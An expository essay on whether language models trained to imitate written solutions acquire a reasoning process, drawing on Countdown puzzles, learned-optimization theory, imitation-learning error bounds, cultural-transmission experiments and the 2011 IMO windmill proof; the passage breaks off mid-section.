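# Imitating the products of human reasoning and acquiring the reasoning process

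## The question, the terms and five tests

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Much of that text consists of solved problems, such as proofs, working programs, answers to exam questions and the moves of chess games. The finished result is the *product* of problem solving. The *process* is the computation that found it, including the options that the solver tried and dropped. It is an open question in machine learning whether a system that learns to reproduce products, or written accounts of reasoning, also acquires a process that finds such products. A very small puzzle shows why the question is hard to settle.

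### One puzzle and three training texts

The task is to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, using each number once and any of the four arithmetic operations. Puzzles of this form come from the game Countdown, and researchers like them because the number of options grows quickly. Here, a player can first combine any of three pairs using any of four operations. Each of these twelve first steps leaves two numbers, which can be combined in four ways. That makes 48 sequences if we count each subtraction and division in only one order, and exactly one of them gives 26.

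A model could meet this puzzle in three kinds of training text:

- The answer alone: 3 × 7 + 5.
- A clean worked solution: 3 × 7 = 21, then 21 + 5 = 26.
- A full record: 5 × 7 = 35, 35 − 3 = 32, no, go back; 35 + 3 = 38, no, go back; 3 × 7 = 21, 21 + 5 = 26, done.

A model trained on the answer alone can learn little more than to associate these numbers and this target with this expression, though from thousands of such answers it could also learn which forms of expression are common. The worked solution adds correct arithmetic and an order of steps, but it doesn't show why 3 × 7 came first, because its writer already knew where that step led. Only the full record includes what a solver does after a failed attempt.

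Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stream of Search (SoS)* that most text used to train language models reflects the outcome of a decision and leaves out the mistakes and recoveries on the way. They therefore wrote out Countdown searches as text, including the dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) prints a record in their format, for making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The solver program starts with 2 × 5, which gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused. Using the 3 gives 13 or 7, so the program goes back and tries 2 × 3. That leads to 11 or 1, so it goes back again and succeeds with 2 + 3 + 5. However, a model trained on such text could learn to write "no, go back" about as often as its examples do, without comparing anything with the target.

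If the target changes to 38, a solver that tries sequences and checks them needs no further training. It compares its results with 38 instead of 26 and accepts 35 + 3, which ended in "go back" earlier. A model that has only tied 3, 5 and 7 to the expression 3 × 7 + 5 gets the new puzzle wrong. But a correct answer would not prove that a model tries and checks, because the model might instead follow a rule such as "for a target in the thirties, multiply the two larger numbers and add the smallest". That rule gives 38 here, but it also gives 38 when the target is 36, where the solution is (5 + 7) × 3.

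### Search, retargetable search and heuristics

*Search* means generating candidate solutions, evaluating them against a target and using the results to choose what to try next. A search is *retargetable* if it takes its target as an input, so that a new target needs no new training. A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of a problem to a good answer without comparing alternatives, like the rule for targets in the thirties.

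The word "search" has wider uses. Classical artificial intelligence, in the tradition of Newell and Simon, defined problem solving as search through a space of possibilities. CompCogNeuro, a website on computational neuroscience, extends the term to planning, learning and evolution. In that wide sense, training a network is also a search through possible settings of its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The open question is about search that the trained network itself carries out.

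In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues drew this line with a definition that much later work adopted. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap, to use their example, keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network that solves number puzzles could do no searching of its own and rely on a solution found during training. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes any given network hard to judge.

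Search can also work without running through complete candidates. *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to look for search inside language models, observes that people often work on the constraints of a problem and break it into smaller ones. Someone who wants to make 38 from 3, 5 and 7 may reason backwards that if the last step is adding 3, then 5 and 7 have to make 35, which they do by multiplication. The solver has derived a new target, 35, for the smaller problem. A procedure that accepts different targets is therefore useful even to a solver that only ever faces one final target.

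### Why the question arises

People are the best-known example of general-purpose search. A person given an unfamiliar puzzle or job can often work out how to do it. Humans acquired this ability through natural selection, which favoured whatever worked, and each person sharpens it through a lifetime of trial and error. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a training procedure. In their analogy, plants run heuristics that selection tuned in advance, while human brains do their own searching and can produce behaviour that never arose during their evolution. They consider the analogy evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

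A language model has a different history. Before any training by reward, developers fit it to text. For a context $x$ (such as the statement of a puzzle) and a sequence of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_H$ (words or pieces of words), a model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta$ to each token given everything before it. Training on $n$ texts looks for the weights that minimise the next-token loss:

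$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi_\theta\left(a^i_h \mid x^i, a^i_{1:h-1}\right)$$

If the model gives the opening "3" of "3 × 7 + 5" a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99, it adds about 0.01. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives the tokens, so a network that ran through all 48 sequences and one that had stored the answer would have the same loss if they gave the tokens the same probabilities.

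Training could still lead to search if search happens to predict well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting what people do may require something like human judgment, and that a system able to reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize. But they also argue that developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, so it is often more efficient to do the optimization during training and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics instead of one that searches.

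A small model of theirs combines the two considerations. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ kinds of instance and that each needs an entirely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the space of options. Building a learned algorithm that performs $x$ bits of search at run time costs $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the remainder over all the instances. Each instance then receives

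$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. One more bit of run-time search pays as long as it costs training fewer than $N$ bits to build, so a more varied environment favours search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and number puzzles break the central one. Many instances share the shape of their solution, which is exactly what a heuristic exploits.

### Imitation and compounding errors

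*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's recorded outputs. Its simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. A known weakness of the method is that once the learner acts for itself, its actions determine which situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead it into a situation the expert never met.

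Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can cost, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action in situations drawn from the expert's runs, and let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1. Then the learner's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ and the expert's $J(\pi^*)$ satisfy

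$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 10. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.1. At 1,000 steps the bound equals the number of steps and is no longer informative, which is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes it as the smaller of $T$ and $\epsilon T^2$. Quadratic growth does occur in some cases. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for one sequence-prediction problem that gives about 4.7 expected mistakes with the same error rate and 100 steps.

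Later work has narrowed the circumstances in which this happens. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the logarithmic loss that language models use. If the expert is deterministic, the model can represent it and all steps share one set of parameters, the model's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with sequence length. If the total possible reward also stays fixed as sequences lengthen, the shortfall does not grow at all, and their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game were consistent with this. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that when the model cannot represent the expert, its error may exceed that of the best model available to it by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. This holds for every objective that adds up losses token by token.

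Written solutions plausibly fall under the unfavourable case. The person who wrote "3 × 7" may have tried several other products first without writing them down, and a model that has to produce the same token straight away may have no room for the computation behind it. The full record eases this difficulty because it includes the wrong turns and how the person recovered from them. Roboticists deliberately collect similar data with a method called DAgger, introduced by Ross and colleagues. They let the learner act, ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and train it again on the enlarged dataset. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still uses a variant of DAgger to study compounding errors. None of these results concerns how a learner arrives at its actions, but they do show why a process is useful to an imitator, since a solver that can tell when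 it has gone wrong does not stay wrong for the rest of the sequence.

### Three places where a process could reside

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to next token, through a fixed number of layers. *Searching for Search* names two obstacles to searching within a single pass. The number of layers strictly limits the number of serial steps, and because a layer cannot pass information back to itself, training has to build a subroutine again at every layer where the network uses it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add that in a search both the next step and the stopping point depend on intermediate results, while a single pass cannot continue until some condition holds. These limits matter more as problems grow, but they still allow a small search, and a sufficiently wide network might well check 48 sequences in parallel.

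Writing tokens lets a language model do more computation than a single pass allows. A *trace* is a written record of intermediate steps, and the trace that a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can write "35 + 3 = 38, no" and use that in later steps. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealised version of the transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can simulate any step-by-step computation of a given length if it writes enough steps. The result does not establish what a transformer learns to do from training on text.

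The last place is the weights. Someone who has solved a hundred number puzzles is usually quicker at the next because something in that person has changed. A model with fixed weights can keep earlier puzzles in its context and consult them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that looking things up in context leaves the weights unchanged, whereas continual learning alters them. If a developer arranges for the weights to change, there is still the question of where the learning comes from. In a discussion under the LessWrong forum post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the post's author answers that it would come from the code that assembles data and runs the training loop, not from anything the model had imitated.

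### Five tests

Counting correct answers does not distinguish between these possibilities because, as Nwadike and colleagues stress, recall, association and search can all lead to the same answer. Five tests provide more evidence, but each has its own limitation.

*New targets.* The experimenter changes only the number the puzzle asks for, as in the move from 26 to 38. Gandhi and colleagues did this systematically by keeping a tenth of the targets between 10 and 100 out of their training data. Success rules out a stored list of answers but not a heuristic that happens to cover the new case, and a model trained on ten thousand similar problems may have many such heuristics. A target of 36 is therefore more informative than 38, because the obvious rule fails on 36.

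*Larger problems.* Four numbers give 1,152 sequences to consider, and five give 46,080. A search procedure that works on three numbers also works on five, given time, but a rule fitted to three numbers does not apply to five. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a sound procedure may run out of space or a small error rate may add up over a long trace. Gandhi and colleagues used only four numbers because a five-number search can fill 60,000 tokens, and their model had room for 4,096.

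*Step fidelity* is the share of written steps that are true of the problem at hand. "5 × 7 = 35" is true, "35 − 3 = 31" is false, and a step that uses the 7 twice breaks the rules even if its arithmetic is right. Nwadike and colleagues, who call the corresponding property validity, recommend mechanical checks wherever the subject allows them. A high score means that the written steps fit the problem, but the answer may still have come first and the sound derivation afterwards. Right answers after mostly false steps suggest that the answers came from somewhere else.

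In a *causal intervention*, the experimenter changes a step, or an activation inside the network, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If the experimenter changes "5 × 7 = 35" to "5 × 7 = 36", a model that relies on the line should continue with 36 − 3 = 33. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the trace is weak evidence about how the model reached it. However, a model that detects and corrects the false step will also give its original answer, even though it processed the line. When the output does change accordingly, this shows that the model uses the information, but not that it compares candidates. Changing an activation may also disturb much else in the network.

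*Effort that follows difficulty* is a sign of search because a searcher stops when it hits the target, so it should take longer on puzzles whose solutions it tries later. Trace length alone is poor evidence, since a model can learn from its training text that large numbers go with long traces and then write at length without searching. It is better to compare puzzles that look equally hard. The solver in the full record, who starts with 5 × 7, reaches the target 38 on the second attempt and 26 on the third, a difference that can't be predicted from the targets alone. Effort that stays the same across puzzles is also ambiguous, because a good heuristic can make search unnecessary. The test also needs a written trace to measure, because a single forward pass runs through the same number of layers for every puzzle.

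## What people copy from each other: puzzle boxes and a bicycle wheel

Children face a problem similar to a language model's. They grow up among tools, words and number systems whose inventors are mostly long dead, and they learn to use them from people who often can't explain why they work. Yet they become capable problem solvers. Experimenters can vary what a human learner sees, from a finished object alone to a full demonstration with an explanation, and then test what the learner can do. This helps to separate what learners get from copying from what they have to contribute themselves.

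### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Adult humans can do many things that other apes cannot, from reading to algebra. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, most of this difference comes from specific skills for communicating with other people and learning from them, rather than from a brain three times as large that improves every kind of thinking. These skills appear early in childhood and let the child learn what earlier generations found out, which is how most other distinctively human abilities develop. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) infer in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of those abilities.

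If humans are simply cleverer than apes, small children should outdo them at everything, whereas the cultural hypothesis predicts an age at which children are ahead only in dealing with other people. To test this, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Ten tasks concerned objects and quantities, and six concerned other people. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

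| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to request a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

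The children's lead was largest on the task that required them to learn a solution by watching. On the physical tasks overall, they only matched the chimpanzees, who were far better at using a stick, although each participant had only one attempt at that. Children of this age therefore already copy solutions much better than apes do, but are not yet better at solving physical problems in general. The hypothesis predicts that the abilities appear in this order.

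Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge another reading of the data. The children did better than both ape species on the three causal tasks that required a judgment before handling any objects, such as finding a reward by its noise. Perhaps humans are better at reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. In that case, children would copy well partly because they already reason well about what a demonstrator is trying to do. Because the experiment tested children at a single age, it also cannot show that their later abilities come from culture.

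### Copying actions and copying results

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, usually reserve the word "imitation" for copying a demonstrator's actions, and call it "emulation" when a learner aims for the same result but finds its own way there. Machine learning researchers use "imitation" more loosely, for reproducing any recorded output.

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten published an experiment with a puzzle box they had devised to separate copying someone's actions from understanding what those actions do. A demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top of the box, then used it to get a reward out through an opening in the front. The poking achieved nothing, because a barrier inside the box kept the stick from reaching the reward from above. Observers could see the barrier only if the box was transparent. Young chimpanzees copied both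 steps when the box was opaque, but mostly dropped the useless one when it was transparent. Three- and four-year-old children mostly copied both steps with either box.

The chimpanzees' behaviour was more sensible for this box, but faithful copying helps when the learner can't see why a step matters. A cook who stops soaking bitter cassava because it seems pointless may leave poison in the food. Psychologists call the children's behaviour over-imitation, and they disagree about its cause. A child may simply copy faithfully, or may reason that an adult who acts so deliberately must have a purpose.

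But children are selective about what they copy. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) cites experiments in which children who wanted to learn a skill left out apparent mistakes and failed attempts and reproduced the action the demonstrator had intended. By contrast, next-token training on a full record of a search rewards a model for predicting the wrong turns as well as the steps that worked.

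In 2009, Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello argued that chimpanzees mostly copy products, so their traditions stay within what an individual could have worked out alone. Humans also copy the process of making something, which lets them preserve and improve techniques that none of them could have invented alone. Researchers call this accumulation the ratchet effect. By "process", however, Tennie, Call and Tomasello meant the visible sequence of actions, which doesn't show the thinking that produced it. A child who copies both steps of the puzzle box learns a complete procedure without learning how anyone would discover it. A clean worked solution to a number puzzle likewise leaves out how someone found it.

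People do not always need to see the actions that produced an object in order to copy it. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* reports this in children. A learner who sees only the finished object can sometimes infer how it was made. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which people built and improved baskets, describes how this could work with a discarded tool. The finder combines the tool's shape with evidence of its purpose, such as scraps of food, to infer what its maker was trying to do. The study adds that such reconstruction becomes less plausible as the construction becomes harder to understand by looking.

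The expression 3 × 7 + 5 is an easy case for this kind of reconstruction because it contains all the operations that produce 26. A long proof or a well-made bow contains much less information about how it was made. In both cases, whoever finds the product has to supply the causal or mathematical reasoning, because the product contains only evidence of it.

### A wheel that improves faster than its makers' understanding

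If people can preserve techniques they don't understand, a group might also improve them without understanding them. Researchers can test this with laboratory chains, in which each participant works on a task for a while and is then replaced by someone who receives some of their work. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen found that such groups built better paper aeroplanes and taller spaghetti towers over successive attempts, even though each builder had no more time than the one before. But these results don't show whether the later builders also understood more.

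Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi measured performance and understanding separately in an experiment run in Lille and published in 2019. A rimless wheel, a little larger than a bicycle's, rolled down a pair of rails on its axle. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible configurations. Participants tried to make the wheel cover one metre as quickly as possible. They chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter set up the real wheel and released it.

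Two properties of the wheel determine its speed. One is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. For a balanced wheel of total mass $M$ and moment of inertia $I$ that rolls without slipping on an axle of radius $r$, the acceleration down a slope of angle $\theta$ is

$$a=\frac{g\sin\theta}{1+I/(Mr^2)}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A weight of mass $m$ at distance $d$ from the axle adds $md^2$ to $I$. The innermost position was 6.5 centimetres from the centre and the outermost about 37, so moving a weight from one to the other increased its contribution about 33 times. This favours keeping all the weights close in. However, the position of the centre of mass matters too. If the top weight sits further out, the wheel starts with its centre of mass above the axle and gains extra energy as that weight falls. The best wheels had to balance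 this gain against the added inertia.

Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five trials, and everyone after the first person could see the previous participant's last two wheels and their speeds. Payment depended partly on the next person's success, so participants had a reason to leave good wheels behind. After the trials, each participant looked at ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

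In the 14 chains where participants passed on only wheels and speeds, the average speed on a participant's last trial rose from about 124 metres per hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The time to travel one metre fell from roughly 29 seconds to 25. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the improvement covered around seven tenths of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum. The average score on the understanding test was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the last. Guessing among the three permitted answers would have given an average of 3.3.

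Another 14 chains could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at a similar rate, and the theories had little effect on overall understanding, but the theories did change what people tried. Of the 56 participants who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and centre of mass. Those who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, then did better on the test questions about inertia and worse on those about centre of mass. Inheriting a theory about centre of mass had the opposite effect. Participants without any theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same uneven understanding, so the inherited theories probably worked by limiting what people tried and therefore what they could observe.

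Participants didn't need a good theory of the wheel, but they were clearly searching for faster designs. They tested each design on the track and used its speed to guide their next choice. Their choices weren't random, since they tended to put the centre of mass where it helps the wheel accelerate. Each new participant in a chain received two designs with their speeds and started searching from there. Most solved problems in text come without a score for alternative solutions, and a model that only learns to reproduce them has no way to test a variation as the participants did.

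Suppose that the next participant had to build the slowest wheel that still reaches the bottom. The two fast wheels they inherited would be little help, whereas someone who understood moment of inertia would move the weights outwards at once. A chain of participants without that understanding could still solve the new problem, but they would need new trials.

### The case for technical reasoning

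François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, who study the psychology of tool use, give understanding a larger role in *The elephant in the room* (2020). They argue that technological progress depends on *technical reasoning*, the largely wordless ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and apply what one learns to new situations. On this view, a person who watches a toolmaker is working out what the movements accomplish more than copying them.

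Osiurak's group also criticized the understanding test in the Lille experiment. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account of their replication in Lyon, points out that one of the test's three possible answers, "no difference", was never correct. A participant who assumed that all three were equally common might have chosen it a third of the time. If so, the average participant was right in about 4.5 of the remaining 6.7 comparisons, or two thirds, where guessing would give one half.

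This could explain why the scores were low, but not as easily why they stayed flat. If every generation chose the wrong option equally often, a real gain of three points would still have appeared as a gain of two. The Lyon group therefore wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option and added a control group that never worked with the wheel. They found that understanding did increase along the chains as the wheels improved.

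Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Their wheels also became faster. The test used the ten pairs from Lille but removed the "no difference" answer. Scores rose only slightly over the generations and did not correlate with wheel speed. But the quality of the participants' written theories, rated from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels after they had practised building them.

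Their alternative measure also has a weakness, because every participant after the first in a chain had read a predecessor's theory, and a theory is itself a product that people can copy. Someone who inherits the sentence "keep the weights close to the axle" can pass on a slightly fuller version without having reasoned it out. Theories and wheels may also have improved together simply because both accumulated along the chain. The comparison pairs avoid this problem to some extent, since participants have to apply their knowledge to wheels they didn't inherit.

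A further result from Lyon is better evidence of where understanding comes from. According to Högberg and colleagues, people who worked with the wheel but received nothing from anyone else also came to understand it better, while people who had not worked with it understood it less well. The first group's own trials were therefore enough to produce some understanding.

Reasoning may also fill in what copying loses. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues found that chains improved even when participants received partial or degraded information. Someone who only copied would be expected to pass the damage on. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) had already found in a computer-based experiment that reasoning plays an important role in producing innovations, although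 groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. Defenders of the Lille result therefore say they never meant to rule out reasoning, and claim instead that improvement in a technology isn't tied to how well individuals understand it.

That narrower claim holds up reasonably well in the replications. People with a partial and often mistaken understanding of the wheel found nearly the best design because they had feedback and a good starting point. The stronger claim, that their understanding does not grow at all, depends on one test that the Lyon group had good reasons to replace. Neither result shows that people learned to search for better designs by inheriting wheels, since all the participants were adults who already knew how to try something, look at the outcome and try again.

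### Can people inherit a way of thinking?

In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes describes a dispute over technical reasoning between two schools. Researchers of the "California school" explain human success by faithful copying without much insight, while those of the "Paris school" credit powerful innate processes that let learners interpret what they observe. Heyes also considers the possibility that culture passes on some of the thinking processes themselves.

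Heyes calls such a process a *cognitive gadget*, meaning that its design comes mainly from cultural evolution and that a child acquires it, if at all, through specific kinds of social interaction. A cognitive instinct, by contrast, is shaped mainly by genetic evolution and develops in much the same way across a wide range of environments. Her main example of a gadget is literacy. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a reading instinct, yet a literate adult carries out a rapid computation on marks that mean nothing to someone who never learned to read. She suggests that technical reasoning could be similar.

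As evidence, Heyes cites differences in over-imitation. Children in Vanuatu copy a sequence of actions, including its useless steps, more faithfully than children in the United States. Technical reasoning should discourage copying useless steps, so the two groups may have acquired it to different degrees. But Heyes also suggests that children everywhere might have the same ability and use it more or less depending on what they think the situation requires. A child who treats the demonstration as a social custom has no reason to leave out the useless steps. The difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence about how either came to reason as it does.

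A more general objection is that some skills appear very early. Yiu and colleagues cite evidence that children have mechanisms for faithful copying early in development, including a well-known study in which newborns appeared to imitate facial gestures. If newborns imitate, they can't have learned it through social interaction, but researchers dispute whether they really do. The results of Herrmann and colleagues fit either account. By two and a half, the children had special social skills that chimpanzees in close contact with humans lacked, which suggests a genetic difference. But the children had also lived in human families all their lives and used language for about a year, so social experience might have built much of the skill.

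It is also unclear how anyone copies a process that takes place inside another person's head. Learning to read, which takes more than looking at finished books, suggests an answer. A teacher sounds out words and corrects the child's attempts until the child can do silently what the two of them first did aloud. In long division, the written procedure shows the intermediate steps, and the learner practises it on new numbers while someone checks the results. In both cases, other people make part of the process observable, and the learner gets feedback on their own attempts.

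People can also pass on the reasons behind a technique. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a hypothetical example of archers who believe that hawk feathers are best for arrows because hawks fly fast. A later archer realises that the feathers work because they form a helical shape, and that turkey feathers twisted into that shape would work even better. Anyone who learns this reason can judge a feather that no teacher mentioned, so the explanation is much more useful than a finished arrow when hawk feathers run out. In the wheel experiment, however, most of the theories that people passed on were incomplete or irrelevant and made their successors explore less.

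If Heyes is right about even some of these cases, imitation can help to pass on a process as well as its products. But a child who learns to read already has speech, attention and the ability to notice and correct a mistake, and so can turn a demonstrated procedure into a skill by using it and finding out where it fails. The human evidence does not show what would happen to a learner who began with none of these abilities and had only the demonstrations. Even the clearest examples concern particular procedures, and teaching someone long division does not by itself teach them to find a method for a new kind of problem.

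### Imitation and innovation in language models

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have applied these ideas to language models, which they see as a new means of cultural transmission, like writing, print or internet search. Yiu and colleagues contrast imitation, which passes knowledge or skill from one agent to another, with innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Cultural progress needs both. In their view, a model gives people efficient access to what others have already found, and its abilities and limits may show how much a learner can gain from transmission alone.

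The study tested this with everyday objects. In one problem, participants had to choose something to hold a hot cup of coffee when no mug sleeve was available. The options were a coffee lid, which people associate with mug sleeves but which doesn't help; a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but would work; and an irrelevant succulent. In another part of the study, participants saw the same objects and had to choose which went best with a mug sleeve. The expected answer there was the lid.

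In the results available in 2023, 42 children aged three to seven chose the associated object 88% of the time when asked what went together, and the useful one 85% of the time when asked to solve the problem. For 30 adults, the figures were 85% and 96%. Yiu and colleagues asked the same questions of five language models then available, including OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's Claude. The models were almost as good as people at finding associations but much worse at choosing a useful substitute, and tended to pick the associated object instead.

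This is a small test with new targets, because the objects stay the same while the goal changes. A system that relies on which words occur together would probably answer "coffee lid" to both questions. Choosing the plant pot would be harder to interpret, because a system could find it with a heuristic such as "thick containers protect the hand".

Another set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Some versions need a single block and others a combination. Four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked out which blocks mattered and used them to turn it on. The researchers then described the children's observations in words to several language models, including Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models struggled to work out the rule. But the comparison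 was uneven, because the children had chosen their own experiments and could follow up a surprising result, while the models had to reason from experiments someone else had chosen.

These results are historical, since they all concern models from around 2023 or earlier. They also support a weaker conclusion than readers may draw from the title *Imitation versus Innovation*. A failure shows only that a particular model did not acquire an ability from its training, and a larger model or one trained on different text might still acquire it. Yiu and colleagues are sceptical that size alone would help, and stress that children are curious and act on the world. Other writers add that models lack the pressures that shaped animals.

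Success by a newer model would also be hard to interpret. Yiu and colleagues found that some models' answers cited the team's own blicket papers as their source, so any retest needs objects and rules that no publication has described. Developers also increasingly train models on the outcomes of their own attempts. If such a model chooses the plant pot, we can't conclude that imitation alone was enough, because the model has also had feedback closer to what the wheel builders got from their track.

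Gopnik returned to the idea of models as cultural technology in a 2025 *Science* article with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) cites that article for the view that AI systems are better understood as a distinct cultural and social technology than as humanlike minds. That view describes the role models play among people and leaves open what they compute. A chess program, for example, is also a technology, and it searches through possible moves. Guilbeault and colleagues treat whether language models reproduce human thinking step by step as an empirical question, and they call the evidence mixed.

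## Written proofs and the search they leave out

A mathematical proof shows that a statement is true, usually without showing how anyone found the argument. A problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, is a clear example because its proof is short and needs no advanced mathematics.

### The windmill problem

Take a finite set of at least two points in the plane, with no three on the same line. Draw a line through one of them and rotate it clockwise about that point, the pivot. When the line meets another point, that point becomes the new pivot, and this continues forever. The task is to show that, for some choice of starting point and line, this "windmill" uses every point as a pivot infinitely often.

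Some starting lines never reach every point. Suppose the points are the corners of a triangle and a point M in the middle. A line that starts by touching the triangle only at one corner will go round the corners forever and never reach M. But if the line starts at M and the corners are A, B and C in clockwise order, the pivots can be M, A, C, M, B, A and so on, which includes all four points.

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2011 shortlist* contains a short proof. If the number of points is odd, it goes as follows:

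- Start with a line through one point that has equally many of the other points on each side. Colour one side orange and the other blue, and let the colours turn with the line.
- When the pivot changes from T to U, T ends up on the side where U was. The number of points on each side therefore stays the same.
- After half a turn, the line is parallel to its starting position with the colours swapped. It must be back in its original place, because a parallel line through any other point would divide the set unequally.
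- Every point except the starting pivot has now changed colour. A point can only do that by meeting the line, which makes it a pivot. Every further half turn repeats this.

With an even number of points, the line starts with one more point on one side than on the other. After half a turn it passes through a different point, but every point except those two has still changed colour.

The problem statement includes nothing about counting points or dividing them in half. The first step of the proof makes sense only to someone who already knows that the count will stay constant and how half a turn will change the colours. Anyone else could just as well start with a line at the edge of the set, where the argument fails.

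This idea was hard to find. *The unexpectedly hard windmill question (2011 IMO, Q2)* (Sanderson and Verma, 2019) reports that only 22 of the 563 contestants got full marks, compared with 170 on another problem meant to be about as difficult. Of the six contestants who fully solved the hardest problem that year, five missed this one. Sanderson and Verma warn that the windmill problem looks much easier once you know the solution. A language model that learns from the written proof has to predict the proof's first line from the problem alone.

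### The thoughts missing from the text

The dissertation *Reasoning beyond Imitating Human Language* makes the strong claim that training on text teaches a model to imitate the outcomes of human reasoning but not the cognitive processes behind them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific claim that depends on how hard the problem is.

On easy problems, they argue, the written steps are the procedure. A textbook solution in school algebra shows roughly what a student should do, in the order in which to do it. One of their examples is

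$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x}-\frac{1}{x}$$

at $x=\pi$. The expression simplifies to 1. GPT-4o and Claude, two leading models at the time, never gave the right value when they had to answer immediately, but a model that wrote out the steps could factor, cancel and subtract its way to it. Each step is easy given the ones before it, so a model that has learned the individual steps can carry out the whole calculation. In this case, copying written reasoning does give the model a usable process.

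Xiang and colleagues write this case as

$$p_{\text{data}}(a\mid q)\propto\int p_{\text{data}}(a\mid s_1,\dots,s_n,q)\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_{\text{data}}(s_t\mid s_{<t},q)\,dS$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, and $S$ is the sequence of written steps $s_1,\dots,s_n$, with $s_{<t}$ denoting all the steps before step $t$. The probability of text under whatever process produced the training data is $p_{\text{data}}$. The product gives the probability of writing a particular sequence of steps, and the factor before it gives the probability of the answer given those steps. The integral adds this up over all possible sequences of steps.

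For hard problems, they propose a different history:

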